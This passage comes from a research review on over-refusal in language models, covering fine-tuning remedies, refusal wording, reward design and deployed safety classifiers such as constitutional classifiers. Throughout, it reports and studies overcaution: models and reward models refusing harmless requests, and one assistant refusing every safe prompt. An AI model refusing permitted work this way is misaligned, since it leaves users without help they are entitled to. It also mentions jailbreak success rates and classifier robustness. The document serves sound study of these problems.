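| Model | OR-Bench refused | PHTest refused | OKTest refused | CoCoNot refused | Unsafe replies to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% → 17% | 25% → 14% | 25% → 14% | 12% → 2% | 28% → 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 29% | 20% → 9% | 13% → 6% | 13% → 4% | 5% → 6% |
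| Llama-3-8B | 41% → 15% | 15% → 10% | 11% → 8% | 6% → 1% | 7% → 9% |

(The paper's tables disagree about the smallest model's OR-Bench result after the extra stage. Two of them imply 7% instead of 17%.)

Both of the larger models became better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Under the bell-curve model, reaching the new OR-Bench rates by raising the refusal threshold alone would have increased unsafe replies to about 25% for both models, but unsafe replies rose by only one or two points. Most of the false refusals that disappeared were therefore avoidable, at least for these models and prompts.

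The paper's explanation of why the remedy worked is less certain. The measured similarity between toxic and lookalike prompts fell substantially after the contrastive stage, but the proof that pushing activations apart must reduce this similarity has a gap. The proof bounds the similarity by the product of two vectors' lengths, then replaces that product with their inner product. This step requires the inner product to be at least as large as the product of the lengths, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it can never be larger, so the replacement is not justified in general.

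A simpler remedy is to add the harmless lookalikes to the fine-tuning data along with the refusals. In this experiment it helped much less than the contrastive stage, and it made the smallest model slightly worse on OR-Bench. But the models still refused between 16% and 26% of the XSTest prompts in their own training data, which suggests that this version of the remedy was weak. The comparison may therefore overstate the advantage of the contrastive stage.

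The contrastive stage also lowered Llama's accuracy on one set of science questions from 56% to 51%, and a judge model chose its replies over those of the standard version only 46% of the time. For the smallest model, that rate fell from 52% to 44% when it was trained for five passes through the contrastive data instead of three.

### The wording of refusals

Researchers can also keep the same harmful prompts and rewrite the replies. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the replies in a safety dataset into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the safety replies.

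The table pools two sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, XSTest and OKTest, and two sets of harmful requests. Partial and overly cautious answers to the harmless prompts count as refusals.

| Safety replies in training | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless refused | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful answered | Mistral-7B: harmless refused | Mistral-7B: harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and rationale | 60% | 2% | 48% | 1% |
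| Statement only | 54% | 3% | 45% | 4% |
| Rationale only | 35% | 3% | 24% | 4% |
| Rationale, generic wording | 37% | 3% | 25% | 4% |
| Rationale naming the request | 25% | 4% | 16% | 6% |

Removing the refusal statement cut Llama's false refusals by almost half and Mistral's by exactly half. Rationales that named the requested action ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") reduced false refusals more than rationales that mentioned only "this kind of behavior".

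Dropping the statement from the training data probably improved both models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Llama's d′ rose from about 1.8 to 2.3. Mistral's stayed at about 2.4 while its harmful answers rose from 1% to 4%, which a change in threshold alone could explain. But Kim and Kim also tested the models on four sets of harder harmful prompts, many of them jailbreaks. Mistral answered 16% of these with the statement in its training data and 15% without it. If only the threshold had moved, the second figure should have been closer to 37%.

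One possible reason the polite opening sentence increases refusals of safe prompts is that the model learns to begin all dangerous-looking conversations in the same way, and picks up the easiest cue for when to do so. Several variations on Llama's training data support this. Moving the refusal statement from the beginning of the reply to the end reduced refusals of XSTest's safe prompts from 61% to 40%. Using 15 differently worded statements instead of a fixed one reduced them to 45%. A fixed opening apparently increases refusals even when its words have nothing to do with refusing. With "Thank you for asking!" before each rationale, the model refused 56% of the safe prompts, compared with 29% for rationales alone.

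Another experiment linked false refusals to particular words. Kim and Kim chose five risky keywords and built five versions of the training data. In each version, only the replies to prompts with one of the keywords, about 51 of the 256 replies, included a refusal statement. They then tested each model on 50 harmless prompts per keyword.

| Keyword | Answered, statement paired with this keyword | Answered, statement paired with another keyword (average) |
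|---|---|---|
| Drug | 70% | 83% |
| Kill | 76% | 83% |
| Money | 36% | 42% |
| Steal | 52% | 66% |
| Shoot | 72% | 89% |

For each keyword, the model trained with refusal statements paired with that keyword answered the fewest prompts. The differences for "kill" and "money" are only about three prompts out of 50, but all five differences are in the same direction, and the harmful training prompts were the same for every model. This is close to direct proof that the form of the training replies can teach a model to refuse because of a word. The effect also spread beyond the chosen keyword. With rationales alone, the model answered 60% of the harmless "money" prompts, but adding a refusal statement for any of the other four keywords lowered that to 42%.

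The same pattern appeared without any fine-tuning. Kim and Kim gave base models a prompt containing a few example exchanges, two of them about safety. Llama refused 19% of XSTest's safe prompts when the replies in the two safety examples gave only a rationale, and 48% when they also included a refusal statement.

### Training on careful answers

Safety data doesn't have to contain refusals. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) created 15,000 training prompts that look harmful but are benign. The reply to each prompt describes the safe and unsafe ways to read the request, answers the safe one, and explains the risks of the unsafe one. They added 1,300 of these examples to 12,000 general ones and fine-tuned base models on the mixture. Some models learned to answer directly and others to reason first.

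The next table shows the results for the two largest models. A reply to a benign prompt counts as a refusal only if it gives no useful help, and a reply to a harmful prompt counts as unsafe only if it includes harmful content.

| Model and general training data | OR-Bench hard set refused | FalseReject test refused | Unsafe answers, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, direct answers | 47% → 23% | 34% → 1% | 1% → 0% |
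| Llama-3-8B, direct answers | 55% → 35% | 43% → 1% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 2% → 0% | 3% → 0% | 55% → 0% |
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 2% → 0% | 3% → 0% | 62% → 0% |

The same kind of extra training examples helped with opposite problems in the two groups of models. The models trained to answer directly were already safe but refused about half of the OR-Bench prompts, so their general training data must have included something that taught refusal. For these models, the extra examples mostly reduced false refusals. The reasoning models initially answered nearly everything, including most harmful requests, and the extra examples mostly made them safer.

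The gains are smaller on prompts unlike those used in training. The FalseReject test prompts come from the same process as the training prompts, which helps explain why refusals on that test fell to about 1%. Llama still refused 35% of the prompts in OR-Bench, which come from a different process.

The reasoning models could also have earned their near-perfect scores without judging whether a request was harmful. The scoring accepts a cautious, partial answer as correct for both benign and harmful prompts, so a model could get full marks by always answering the innocent reading of a request and warning about the harmful one. That may be a good policy for an assistant. But a moderator has to decide whether to remove a post, and a model that had learned only this policy would be no better at moderation.

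### A model with an explicit harm label

In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) made the judgment about harm visible by inserting a "safety bit" halfway through a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A small classifier inside the model sets the bit to "safe" or "unsafe" based on the prompt. The remaining layers produce a helpful reply if the bit is "safe" and a refusal otherwise.

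The classifier's training data contained 18,000 everyday instructions labelled safe and 18,000 prompts labelled unsafe because each had drawn at least one unsafe reply from a model. The later layers were then trained on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one helpful and one a stock refusal, so that the classifier's safe/unsafe bit alone determined which reply to give.

| Version | XSTest safe prompts answered | XSTest unsafe prompts refused |
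|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Bit set by the classifier | 32.8% | 99.5% |
| Bit fixed at "safe" | 95.2% | 39.0% |

When the bit was fixed at "safe", the model behaved much like the original, so the false refusals came from the classifier's labels. This makes it one of the few training experiments to measure harm labelling itself. The classifier wrongly flagged about 67% of the safe prompts in XSTest, including the question about killing a Python process.

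The classifier had separated safe from unsafe prompts almost perfectly when tested on new prompts from the same sources as its training data. The safe half of that data consisted of everyday instructions, so the classifier could do very well by treating words such as "kill" as signs of harm, much as the probes that Wang and colleagues tested did. A developer who measured false positives only on held-out data from these sources would have found almost none.

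On XSTest, the classifier separated safe from unsafe prompts somewhat better than the original model's refusals did, but its threshold for flagging was far lower. Its rates imply a d′ of about 2.1, compared with 1.4 for the refusals, and a c of −1.5, compared with +0.9. The d′ of 2.1 is rough, because the classifier missed only one of the 200 unsafe prompts, and a second miss would lower it to about 1.9.

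Feng and colleagues emphasise the model's resistance to attack. Its average attack success rate across three sets of harmful questions was about 2%, compared with 24% for the original model. This is less impressive because the model also refuses two thirds of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and the three sets contained no harmless questions that could have revealed this over-refusal. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems also fell from 36% to 24%. The researchers suspect that narrow training data caused most of the over-refusal and the loss of ability, and that more varied data would help with both.

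### Aligned and uncensored models as labellers

Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, found that models with substantial safety training labelled hate speech more accurately than "uncensored" models, which have very little. Strict accuracy was 69.0% for the safety-trained models and 64.1% for the uncensored ones. If safety training damaged a model's judgment about harm, the uncensored models should have done better. An early preprint by Selvaganapathy and Nasim gave 78.7% for the safety-trained models and the same 64.1% for the others, so the gap shrank from 14.6 points to 4.9.

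The comparison is evidence against the idea that safety training makes a model a worse judge overall. But higher accuracy doesn't rule out over-flagging, because equally accurate models can err in opposite directions. Without the false-positive and false-negative rates, the comparison is only weak evidence about which way the aligned models err.

The study compared censored and uncensored models as people deploy them, so the two groups can differ in size, base model and other training as well as in alignment. The process that makes a model uncensored might also weaken its other skills. Selvaganapathy and Nasim attribute the gap to "censorship-as-deployed" rather than to safety alignment in isolation.

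They also asked the models to take on political personas, which shifted the uncensored models' verdicts more than the aligned models'. The aligned models' stability is useful in a moderator that is supposed to apply one policy to everyone, but it could also make them harder to correct if their default threshold is wrong. Both groups were overconfident and did badly on irony.

### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

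Whether the refusal experiments apply to labelling depends on whether safety training changes a model's judgment of what is harmful or only how the model acts on that judgment.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, found that models have distinct internal signals for harmfulness and refusal. Strengthening the harmfulness signal could make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while strengthening the refusal signal tended to make it refuse without reversing its judgment about harm. Zhao, the paper's lead author, notes that a model can refuse an instruction it internally judges harmless. In that case, the model hasn't mistaken the instruction for a harmful one, and it might label the text correctly if asked.

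Used as a classifier, the harm signal detected unsafe inputs about as well as Llama Guard 3 8B or better across different jailbreak methods. It also changed little when further training made a model accept harmful instructions. If ordinary safety training works similarly, it may change refusals a lot while leaving the model's underlying judgment of harm mostly intact. But the models in that experiment learned to refuse less, and training them to refuse more could affect the harm signal differently.

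The internal signals aren't always easy to separate either. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* grouped XSTest's prompts by their activations in safety-trained models, without using the labels. At every layer, the groups matched the correct toxic or harmless label for fewer than 76% of prompts. A method that learns from labels can find a signal that unsupervised grouping misses, so the two results are compatible. They suggest that any harm signal in these models isn't the most prominent difference between harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them.

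Refusal rates alone can't show whether a model's recognition of harm has changed or the way it acts on that recognition. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that the remedies would differ. If the model still recognises harm but doesn't act on it properly, the developer should repair the link between recognition and response. If the recognition itself has deteriorated, the model needs more or better safety data. The researchers tried to distinguish these cases by examining the internals of their own models, but withdrew the result because their method wasn't reliable enough.

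### From refusals to labels

The similarity equation gives some reason to expect that refusal training will affect labels less than it affects refusals. Training on a refusal raises the probability of its opening words. When a model answers a labelling question with (A) or (B), its choice depends on the relative probability of the two letters, and making "I'm sorry" more likely doesn't directly change that. The most direct form of spillover would be a refusal to label, as when Claude models declined to assess protein sequences. The same reasoning applies to the experiments on refusal statements, since a one-letter verdict has no polite opening to remove.

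The contrastive remedy is more likely to carry over to labelling. It changes the activations in the middle of the model, before the model selects a reply, and labelling may use the same activations. If so, a model that has learned to distinguish a question about killing a process from one about killing a person should also label them more accurately. The paper tested only replies, so this is still a prediction.

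Language models used as labellers make mistakes that resemble those of over-cautious assistants. In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues tested several models on texts that varied hatefulness and swearing separately. The models did worst on hateful texts without profanity and on harmless texts with it, which suggests that they relied too much on swear words. Zhang and colleagues had earlier described false positives on implicit hate speech as the same exaggerated caution that XSTest detects in refusals. But the mistakes in labelling and the refusals may have different causes. Conventional toxicity classifiers, which aren't trained to refuse, also react to single words, and a chat model could have learned to do so from ordinary text before its safety training began.

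There is better evidence that a labeller's own training examples affect the direction of its errors. CoPE, which learned from texts paired with conflicting policies, is one case. *Beyond Hate* (2026), a study of moderating posts that combine images and text, is another. It compared models trained on a single "hateful" label and models trained on finer labels that separate incivility from intolerance. With the single label, the open models rarely flagged harmless posts but missed many harmful ones. The finer labels made the two error rates more equal, mainly by reducing misses, without substantially increasing false flags. The single label had caused under-flagging here, so poor training data doesn't always push a classifier towards caution.

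None of the refusal experiments gave the retrained models a labelling task, although adding one would have taken little work. A researcher could have the versions of Llama that Kim and Kim trained, or six models with different amounts of safety data, label the same mixture of harmful texts, lookalikes and ordinary messages. If refusal training changes only how models respond to harm, every version should have about the same labelling error rates. If it lowers their threshold for calling something harmful, FPR and recall should both rise as the amount of safety data increases, while d′ stays constant. If it teaches them to react to words, false positives should increase mainly on the lookalikes, and d′ on those texts should fall.

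## Reward design and human preference data

Besides its training examples, a model's readiness to refuse depends on what the reward in reinforcement learning charges for each kind of error.

### How a reward can favour refusal

Suppose a developer uses these invented rewards.

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | −10 | 1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0.9 |

If a request has a probability p of being harmful, answering scores (1 − p) − 10p on average and refusing scores 0.9(1 − p). Refusing scores higher when 10p is greater than 0.1(1 − p), or when p is above about 1%. A model that maximises this reward will therefore refuse a request that is 98% likely to be harmless. This is the cost-based threshold again, since a needless refusal loses 0.1 points and a harmful answer loses 10.

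The threshold rises quickly once a needless refusal costs more.

| Reward for refusing a harmless request | Refusal pays when p is above |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% |
| 0 | 9% |
| −4 | 33% |
| −9 | 50% |

The mix of training prompts also affects how often a model refuses, as it does for classifiers trained on balanced data. If a needless refusal earns a reward of 0, and half of a group of requests that the model can't tell apart are harmful in training, the model learns to refuse the whole group, even if only 1% of such requests are harmful in real use.

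Refusal can also be self-sustaining, because reinforcement learning scores only the replies the model writes. A model that nearly always refuses some kind of request will seldom write the answer that would have earned a higher reward.

### Too few bad refusals in the data

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) accidentally produced an extreme case of over-refusal at OpenAI, which they describe in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. Annotators who knew the company's policies rated four replies to each prompt from 1 to 7, and the team trained a reward model on these ratings and a much larger set of ratings for helpfulness. The resulting assistant had a perfect safety score but refused every safe prompt in the evaluation.

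Annotators had been asked for varied replies but not told how often a safe prompt should come with a refusal for them to mark down. Only a third of the safe prompts had one, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model learned to score a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer, much like the 0.9 in the example. The safety ratings made up only 1% of its training data.

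The team fixed the data by including a refusal among the low-rated replies to every safe prompt. An assistant trained on the corrected data no longer refused everything and became the baseline for the study's main experiment.

### Rules as part of the reward

Mu and colleagues' alternative was to write the policy into the reward instead of relying on a reward model to learn it from ratings. They broke the policy into propositions, which are simple statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" or "is judgmental". A language model acting as grader reads each reply and gives the probability that each proposition is true. The total reward is

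R = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is a probability from the grader, and each w is a weight. Some of the φs combine several propositions into a class such as "ideal" or "contains disallowed content". There are between 18 and 23 of them, depending on whether the right response is to comply, to refuse briefly or to decline with sympathy.

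To set the weights, the team had a model write four replies of known quality to each prompt. For a prompt that the assistant should refuse, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and a reply with the forbidden content. For every pair in which reply a should rank above reply b, the fitting procedure minimises

max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a))

which falls to zero once the better reply scores at least one point more. With so few weights, this takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Human labels were needed for only 518 replies, which the team used to tune the grader's instructions.

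During training, the rules lower the reward for every needless refusal the assistant writes, even if no annotator thought to include such a case.

The next table gives the human evaluation of the largest models, which were comparable in size to GPT-4.

| Training | Safe prompts refused | Replies with disallowed content |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| With human safety data | 15.3% | 0% |
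| With rules | 3.0% | 2.7% |

Human safety data raised over-refusal by 13.4 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for the rules. The evaluators belonged to the research team but didn't know which model had written each reply.

The last column understates how often harmful requests succeeded, because most of the replies it covers (about 330, as its standard errors imply) were to safe prompts. On 790 unsafe prompts from real chatbot conversations, an automated check found disallowed content in 31% of replies from the helpfulness-only model, 4% from the model with rules and 0.2% from the model with human safety data. The model with rules avoided most of the over-refusal but produced disallowed content more often than the model with human safety data.

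Mu and colleagues also added the rules to two reward models that already produced over-cautious assistants. In medium-sized models, over-refusal fell by about 16 percentage points when they added the rules to the reward model trained on human safety data, and by about 10 points with one trained on outdated safety data. (The headings of a table in the paper's appendix conflict with its text, so these figures follow the text.)

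### Reward models that lean in opposite directions

Published reward models differ widely in how they score refusals. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, which gives a reward model a prompt with one good and one bad reply and counts how often the model scores the good one higher. It includes 154 XSTest prompts for which the good reply is a refusal and 250 for which it is an answer. The d' and c values in the table are calculated by treating a preference for the refusal as a flag.

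| Model | Should refuse: correct | Should respond: correct | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 97.4% | 93.6% | 3.5 | −0.2 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | 85.7% | 90.4% | 2.4 | +0.1 |
| StableLM-2-12B-Chat | 91.6% | 56.8% | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 80.5% | 41.6% | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| UltraRM-13B | 66.2% | 94.8% | 2.0 | +0.6 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 51.3% | 92.4% | 1.5 | +0.7 |

Qwen1.5 scored the refusal higher for 58% of the prompts that should have been answered. StableLM and Zephyr distinguish prompts that should be refused from those that should be answered about equally well (their d' is almost the same), but StableLM is biased towards refusal about as strongly as Zephyr is biased towards compliance. Lambert and colleagues attribute bias towards compliance to a focus on helpfulness without much notion of safety. Starling did well on both kinds of prompt, so a reward model doesn't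 have to do worse on one to do well on the other, at least on prompts as simple as XSTest's.

Four of the six are chat models trained with DPO, and only Starling and UltraRM are separate reward models that a developer would use in reinforcement learning. Lambert and colleagues inferred the chat models' rewards from how much more likely each reply had become during training. Those four rows therefore describe the preferences the chat models had learned.

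Newer benchmarks are less useful for this question. *RM-Bench* (2024) has 157 safety prompts that a model should answer and 284 that it should refuse, but its main results combine them. A reward model that always preferred refusals would score 64%. The best model in the main table, a Skywork reward model, scored 95.7%, so it can't have strongly favored either refusing or answering.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports safety scores of 88% to 97% for the leading reward models. Each safety item has one correct reply, which declines the request, and three incorrect replies, which comply. A reward model that always preferred refusals could therefore score 100%, and the benchmark has no equivalent of the "should respond" column that exposed Qwen1.5's over-refusal. Malik and colleagues also found that high benchmark scores didn't guarantee a good assistant after reinforcement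 learning, particularly when the reward model and the assistant had different origins.

Reward models can also disagree with users about what a good refusal looks like. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) asked 480 people to imagine making requests for innocent or malicious reasons and to rate the replies. They rated full answers highest, followed by partial compliance, meaning general information without actionable details. Flat refusals lowered ratings more than twice as much as partial compliance did.

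Five reward models and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, often ranked partial compliance last. Several ranked flat refusal first when the user's motive was malicious, while two ranked full compliance first for harmful-looking requests regardless of motive. Training an assistant on most of these rewards would do little to encourage partial compliance, the response that users minded least. The participants were all in the United States. They saw one prewritten reply at a time, so their preferences may not hold in longer conversations.

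### Separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

Kim and Kumar tried to improve a model's ability to distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones by changing how it reasons. They argue that reasoning in current safety-trained models is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made. If a model's reasoning doesn't explore how a request could be harmful, it can't establish that an ambiguous request is innocent. They therefore rewarded their 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, for harmful reasoning as well as for safe answers.

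For harmful prompts, OpenAI's moderation service scores the reasoning and the answer separately for harm, from 0 to 1. The reward for the reasoning is its harm score, capped at 0.3, and the reward for the answer is one minus its harm score. For harmless prompts, the reward for the whole reply is the average of a helpfulness score from a Skywork reward model and a score from GPT-5-mini for not refusing. Training used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and a tenth of the harmless ones came from OR-Bench.

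The first version added the two rewards for harmful prompts and applied the sum to the whole reply. Answers soon became about as safe as possible, so the model could earn more only by making its reasoning more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made those answers less helpful. Kim and Kumar then skipped replies whose answers were already fully safe, but the reasoning became less harmful instead of more. Applying each reward only to its own part of the reply solved both problems.

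They measured safety as the share of attacks the model withstood, and compliance as the share of ambiguous but harmless prompts it answered. They plotted both rates for each model and summarised them with a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of their squares.

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| SEAR, 1.5B | 0.930 |
| Same base, rewards summed over the whole reply | 0.910 |
| TARS, 7B (an earlier safety-trained model) | 0.909 |
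| Same base, reward for a safe answer only | 0.892 |

The combined score limits how high each error rate can be but doesn't determine either one. SEAR's score of 0.930 means that neither of its error rates can be above about 15%, while the 0.892 scored by the model rewarded only for safe answers means that either could be as high as 23%. If each model's two error rates were equal, they would be 7% for SEAR and 11% for the other model.

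A change in threshold alone could produce an improvement of this size. A model that withstands 98% of attacks and answers 80% of harmless prompts scores 0.895, while one that manages 93% on both scores 0.930, yet both have a d' of about 2.9. Kim and Kumar have better evidence for their explanation from a test in which they inserted several sentences of harmful reasoning before the model continued. SEAR's answers had average safety scores of 0.90 and 0.82 on two sets of harmful prompts, compared with 0.87 and 0.77 for the model rewarded only for safe answers. SEAR is better at recovering from harmful reasoning, which makes it safer, but this doesn't directly show that it refuses fewer harmless requests.

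### Grading the reply instead of the request

The rewards described so far treat refusing and answering as the main choices. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to look for replies between the two. In one example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered a request for technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance, but flatly refused a request for the same details that was worded slightly more suspiciously.

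Safe-completion training grades the reply, with the reward

r = h × s

where s measures how well the reply follows the safety policy and h measures how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. A serious violation has an s of zero. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative.

OpenAI's policy, for example, allows a model to explain in general terms how car thieves work. With invented scores, a bare refusal might receive a reward of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, a refusal with useful advice 0.4, an overview of well-known methods 0.7, and detailed instructions 0. The model gets the highest reward by giving the overview, and it doesn't have to determine whether the user is a thief.

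This reward never falls below zero, so a dangerous reply earns no less than a useless one. A full answer earns 1 if the grader passes it and 0 if not, while the overview earns 0.7. The full answer therefore has the higher expected reward whenever its chance of failing is below 30%. In the first example of this section, a 1% chance of harm was enough to give refusal the higher expected reward. Safe-completion training therefore depends heavily on a safety grader that reliably catches violations.

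Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in the method of safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and sampled four replies to each. Safe-completion training made replies to ambiguous prompts safer, and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. (Replies to malicious requests about illegal activity became slightly less safe, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor.)

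Among safe replies, helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 4 rose slightly on benign and ambiguous prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. The large gain is weak evidence about over-refusal because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety advice 2, so a model can gain a point on malicious prompts by refusing more informatively. The small gain on benign prompts is the relevant one, but it could come from fewer refusals, better answers or both.

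In a human evaluation of 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, reviewers judged 90% of the new version's replies safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version in 30%, with the rest tied. The reviewers hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, so these results don't simply reflect agreement with the grader used in training.

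GPT-5 improved more over o3, with safety up 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) pursues the same idea without changing which requests the model refuses. It steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives, so harmless users still get refusals just as often, but each refusal does them less harm.

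### One tradeoff curve or a better one

Changing the rewards changes the value of p above which refusal has the higher expected reward. If the model's estimate of p were fixed, reward design would only set the operating point, but training also changes the model that makes the estimate. Comparing d' before and after training with a new reward shows whether the model has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

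Mu and colleagues' results for medium-sized assistants allow a rough test. The table shows the d' implied by the assistants' rates of over-refusal and disallowed content. The appendix's two columns may be swapped, but that would not change d'.

| Reward model | d' without rules | d' with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Human safety data | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Outdated safety data | 2.7 | 3.4 |

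Adding rules to the reward model trained on human safety data cut over-refusal by 16 points, but disallowed content rose from 0.7% to 3.8% of replies. The d' score, which measures how well the assistant separates requests it should refuse from those it should answer, barely changed. The largest models show much the same pattern, with a d' of 3.4 for human safety data and 3.2 for rules. The rules gave a better balance between the two errors, which raises the paper's headline F1 score, but they did not make the assistant better at telling the requests apart.

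The bottom row is different. With the outdated reward model, the rules reduced both errors, which no change in threshold could do. The old ratings presumably taught distinctions that no longer matched the policy, and the rules corrected them. (All these values are approximate, partly because the rate of disallowed content may include replies to safe prompts.)

Two further experiments in the study more clearly separate the effect of moving the threshold from that of changing the curve. When Mu and colleagues trained on a larger share of prompts that called for refusal, the assistant became safer but refused more harmless requests, as it would if only its threshold had moved. When they used larger language models as graders, over-refusal fell while safety stayed about the same. The smallest grader judged propositions correctly 44% of the time and the largest 94%. A more accurate reward therefore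 improved the curve, which means at least some of the over-refusal under the weaker graders was avoidable.

Safe-completion training also improved on the old trade-off between safety and helpfulness, since human reviewers found its replies more helpful and no less safe. But some of that gain came from adding a third option besides complying and refusing, and d' doesn't measure that. The nearest equivalent for a classifier is a label such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial", and someone still has to decide how to handle the texts given that label.

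## False positives in deployed safeguards

A company that runs a classifier on live traffic can't set the share of harmful texts or label every text, as researchers can in a laboratory test, and each false positive affects a customer. Anthropic has published figures for several of its classifiers, and outsiders have tested some of them.

### From written rules to training data

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains classifiers to stop its models from helping with weapons. The training starts from a "constitution", a list of rules about what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals.

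A language model without safety training then writes requests for every category on both lists, along with harmful and harmless replies. Another model removes any refusals. The team translates and rephrases the examples to produce more of them, and adds a pool of ordinary requests. Because the labels come from the rules, a developer can change what the classifier flags by editing a rule, generating new examples and retraining.

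One classifier checks the user's request. A second scores the reply as the assistant writes it, and stops the reply once the score crosses a threshold. To set the thresholds, Sharma and colleagues looked for the settings that caught the most attacks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives. For example, on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, the false positive rate could rise by at most half a percentage point. With fixed limits, they didn't have to state how many false positives they would accept to avoid missing one attack, although any such limit implies an answer.

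Including the examples generated from the harmless half of the constitution also improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%. A classifier that confuses harmless chemistry with weapons needs a high threshold to stay within the limits on false positives, and a high threshold lets more attacks through. In preliminary experiments, the team also reduced false positives by finding harmless topics that one version over-flagged and adding them to the rules for the next.

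The team used a language model to generate new attacks, but training on all the successful ones produced classifiers that over-flagged. The team then kept only the attacks that had drawn a real answer to the harmful question, and sometimes added a similar number of harmless questions about dangerous topics.

### Classifiers built from safety-trained models

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a classifier should start from a model that has already had safety training. They fine-tuned three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku on the same data: the base model, one trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, and one with further training to be only helpful. The base model made the best classifier.

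They suggest that safety training had taught the model an idea of harm that conflicted with the constitution. For example, such a model might treat all discussion of explosives as harmful when the rules cover only those used in chemical weapons. The comparison is close to the labelling experiment that the studies of refusal training lack, and it is evidence against the view that safety training leaves a model's judgment of harm intact. But the version trained only to be helpful also did worse than the base model, so assistant training in general may be the cause. The comparison also doesn't show whether the weaker classifiers would have over-flagged or under-flagged at an ordinary threshold.

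### Refusals on ordinary traffic and on chemistry

The first version of the system was built to resist attack at almost any price. The next table compares it with later versions.

| Classifiers | Content | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, several kinds of weapon | Traffic on Claude.ai | about 44% |
| Improved, several kinds of weapon | Traffic on Claude.ai | about 1.7% |
| Improved, chemical weapons only | Traffic on Claude.ai | 0.38% more than without classifiers |
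| Improved, chemical weapons only | Users' chemistry questions | 3.4% more than without classifiers |
| Improved, chemical weapons only | MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% |
| Improved, chemical weapons only | GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% |

Most of the prototype's false positives were avoidable. The improved version blocked far less traffic, and fewer attacks from the earlier tests succeeded against it, so the improvement can't have come only from raising the threshold. However, the attackers had designed those attacks for the prototype, so the result probably overstates how well the improved version resists attacks.

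The 0.38-percentage-point rise in the refusal rate comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and the true rise could be from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so the rise is a good approximation of the classifiers' false positive rate. With the classifiers, the assistant refused more than 95% of attacks of kinds kept out of training, compared with 14% without them.

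MMLU is a set of exam questions on school and university subjects, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions that are hard even for experts. Both sets are harmless, but the same classifiers blocked GPQA's chemistry questions 17 times as often.

Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers weren't capable enough to follow advanced chemistry. When they compared classifiers of different sizes at the same robustness, the larger ones generally had lower false positive rates on both sets. All the classifiers were tested on the same questions, so the smaller ones' extra false positives came from weak discrimination and not from any real overlap between exam chemistry and weapons. However, the comparison held robustness at only 20%, and the advantage of size could differ at the catch rates a deployed system needs.

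### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that uses less compute. A probe reads the assistant's internal activations during every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. A weighted average of the two scores then determines the decision. The probe can have a low threshold because the larger classifier provides a second check. The system ultimately flags 0.05% of queries, or about one in 110 of those the probe sends on.

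Cunningham and colleagues train the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't cause a whole reply to be flagged. They also penalise the probe heavily during training if it assigns a high probability of harm at any point in a harmless exchange.

The 0.05% figure is the share of a month of real traffic from December 2025 that the system flagged in a trial run. The false positive rate is therefore at most about 0.05%, but the figure doesn't measure precision.

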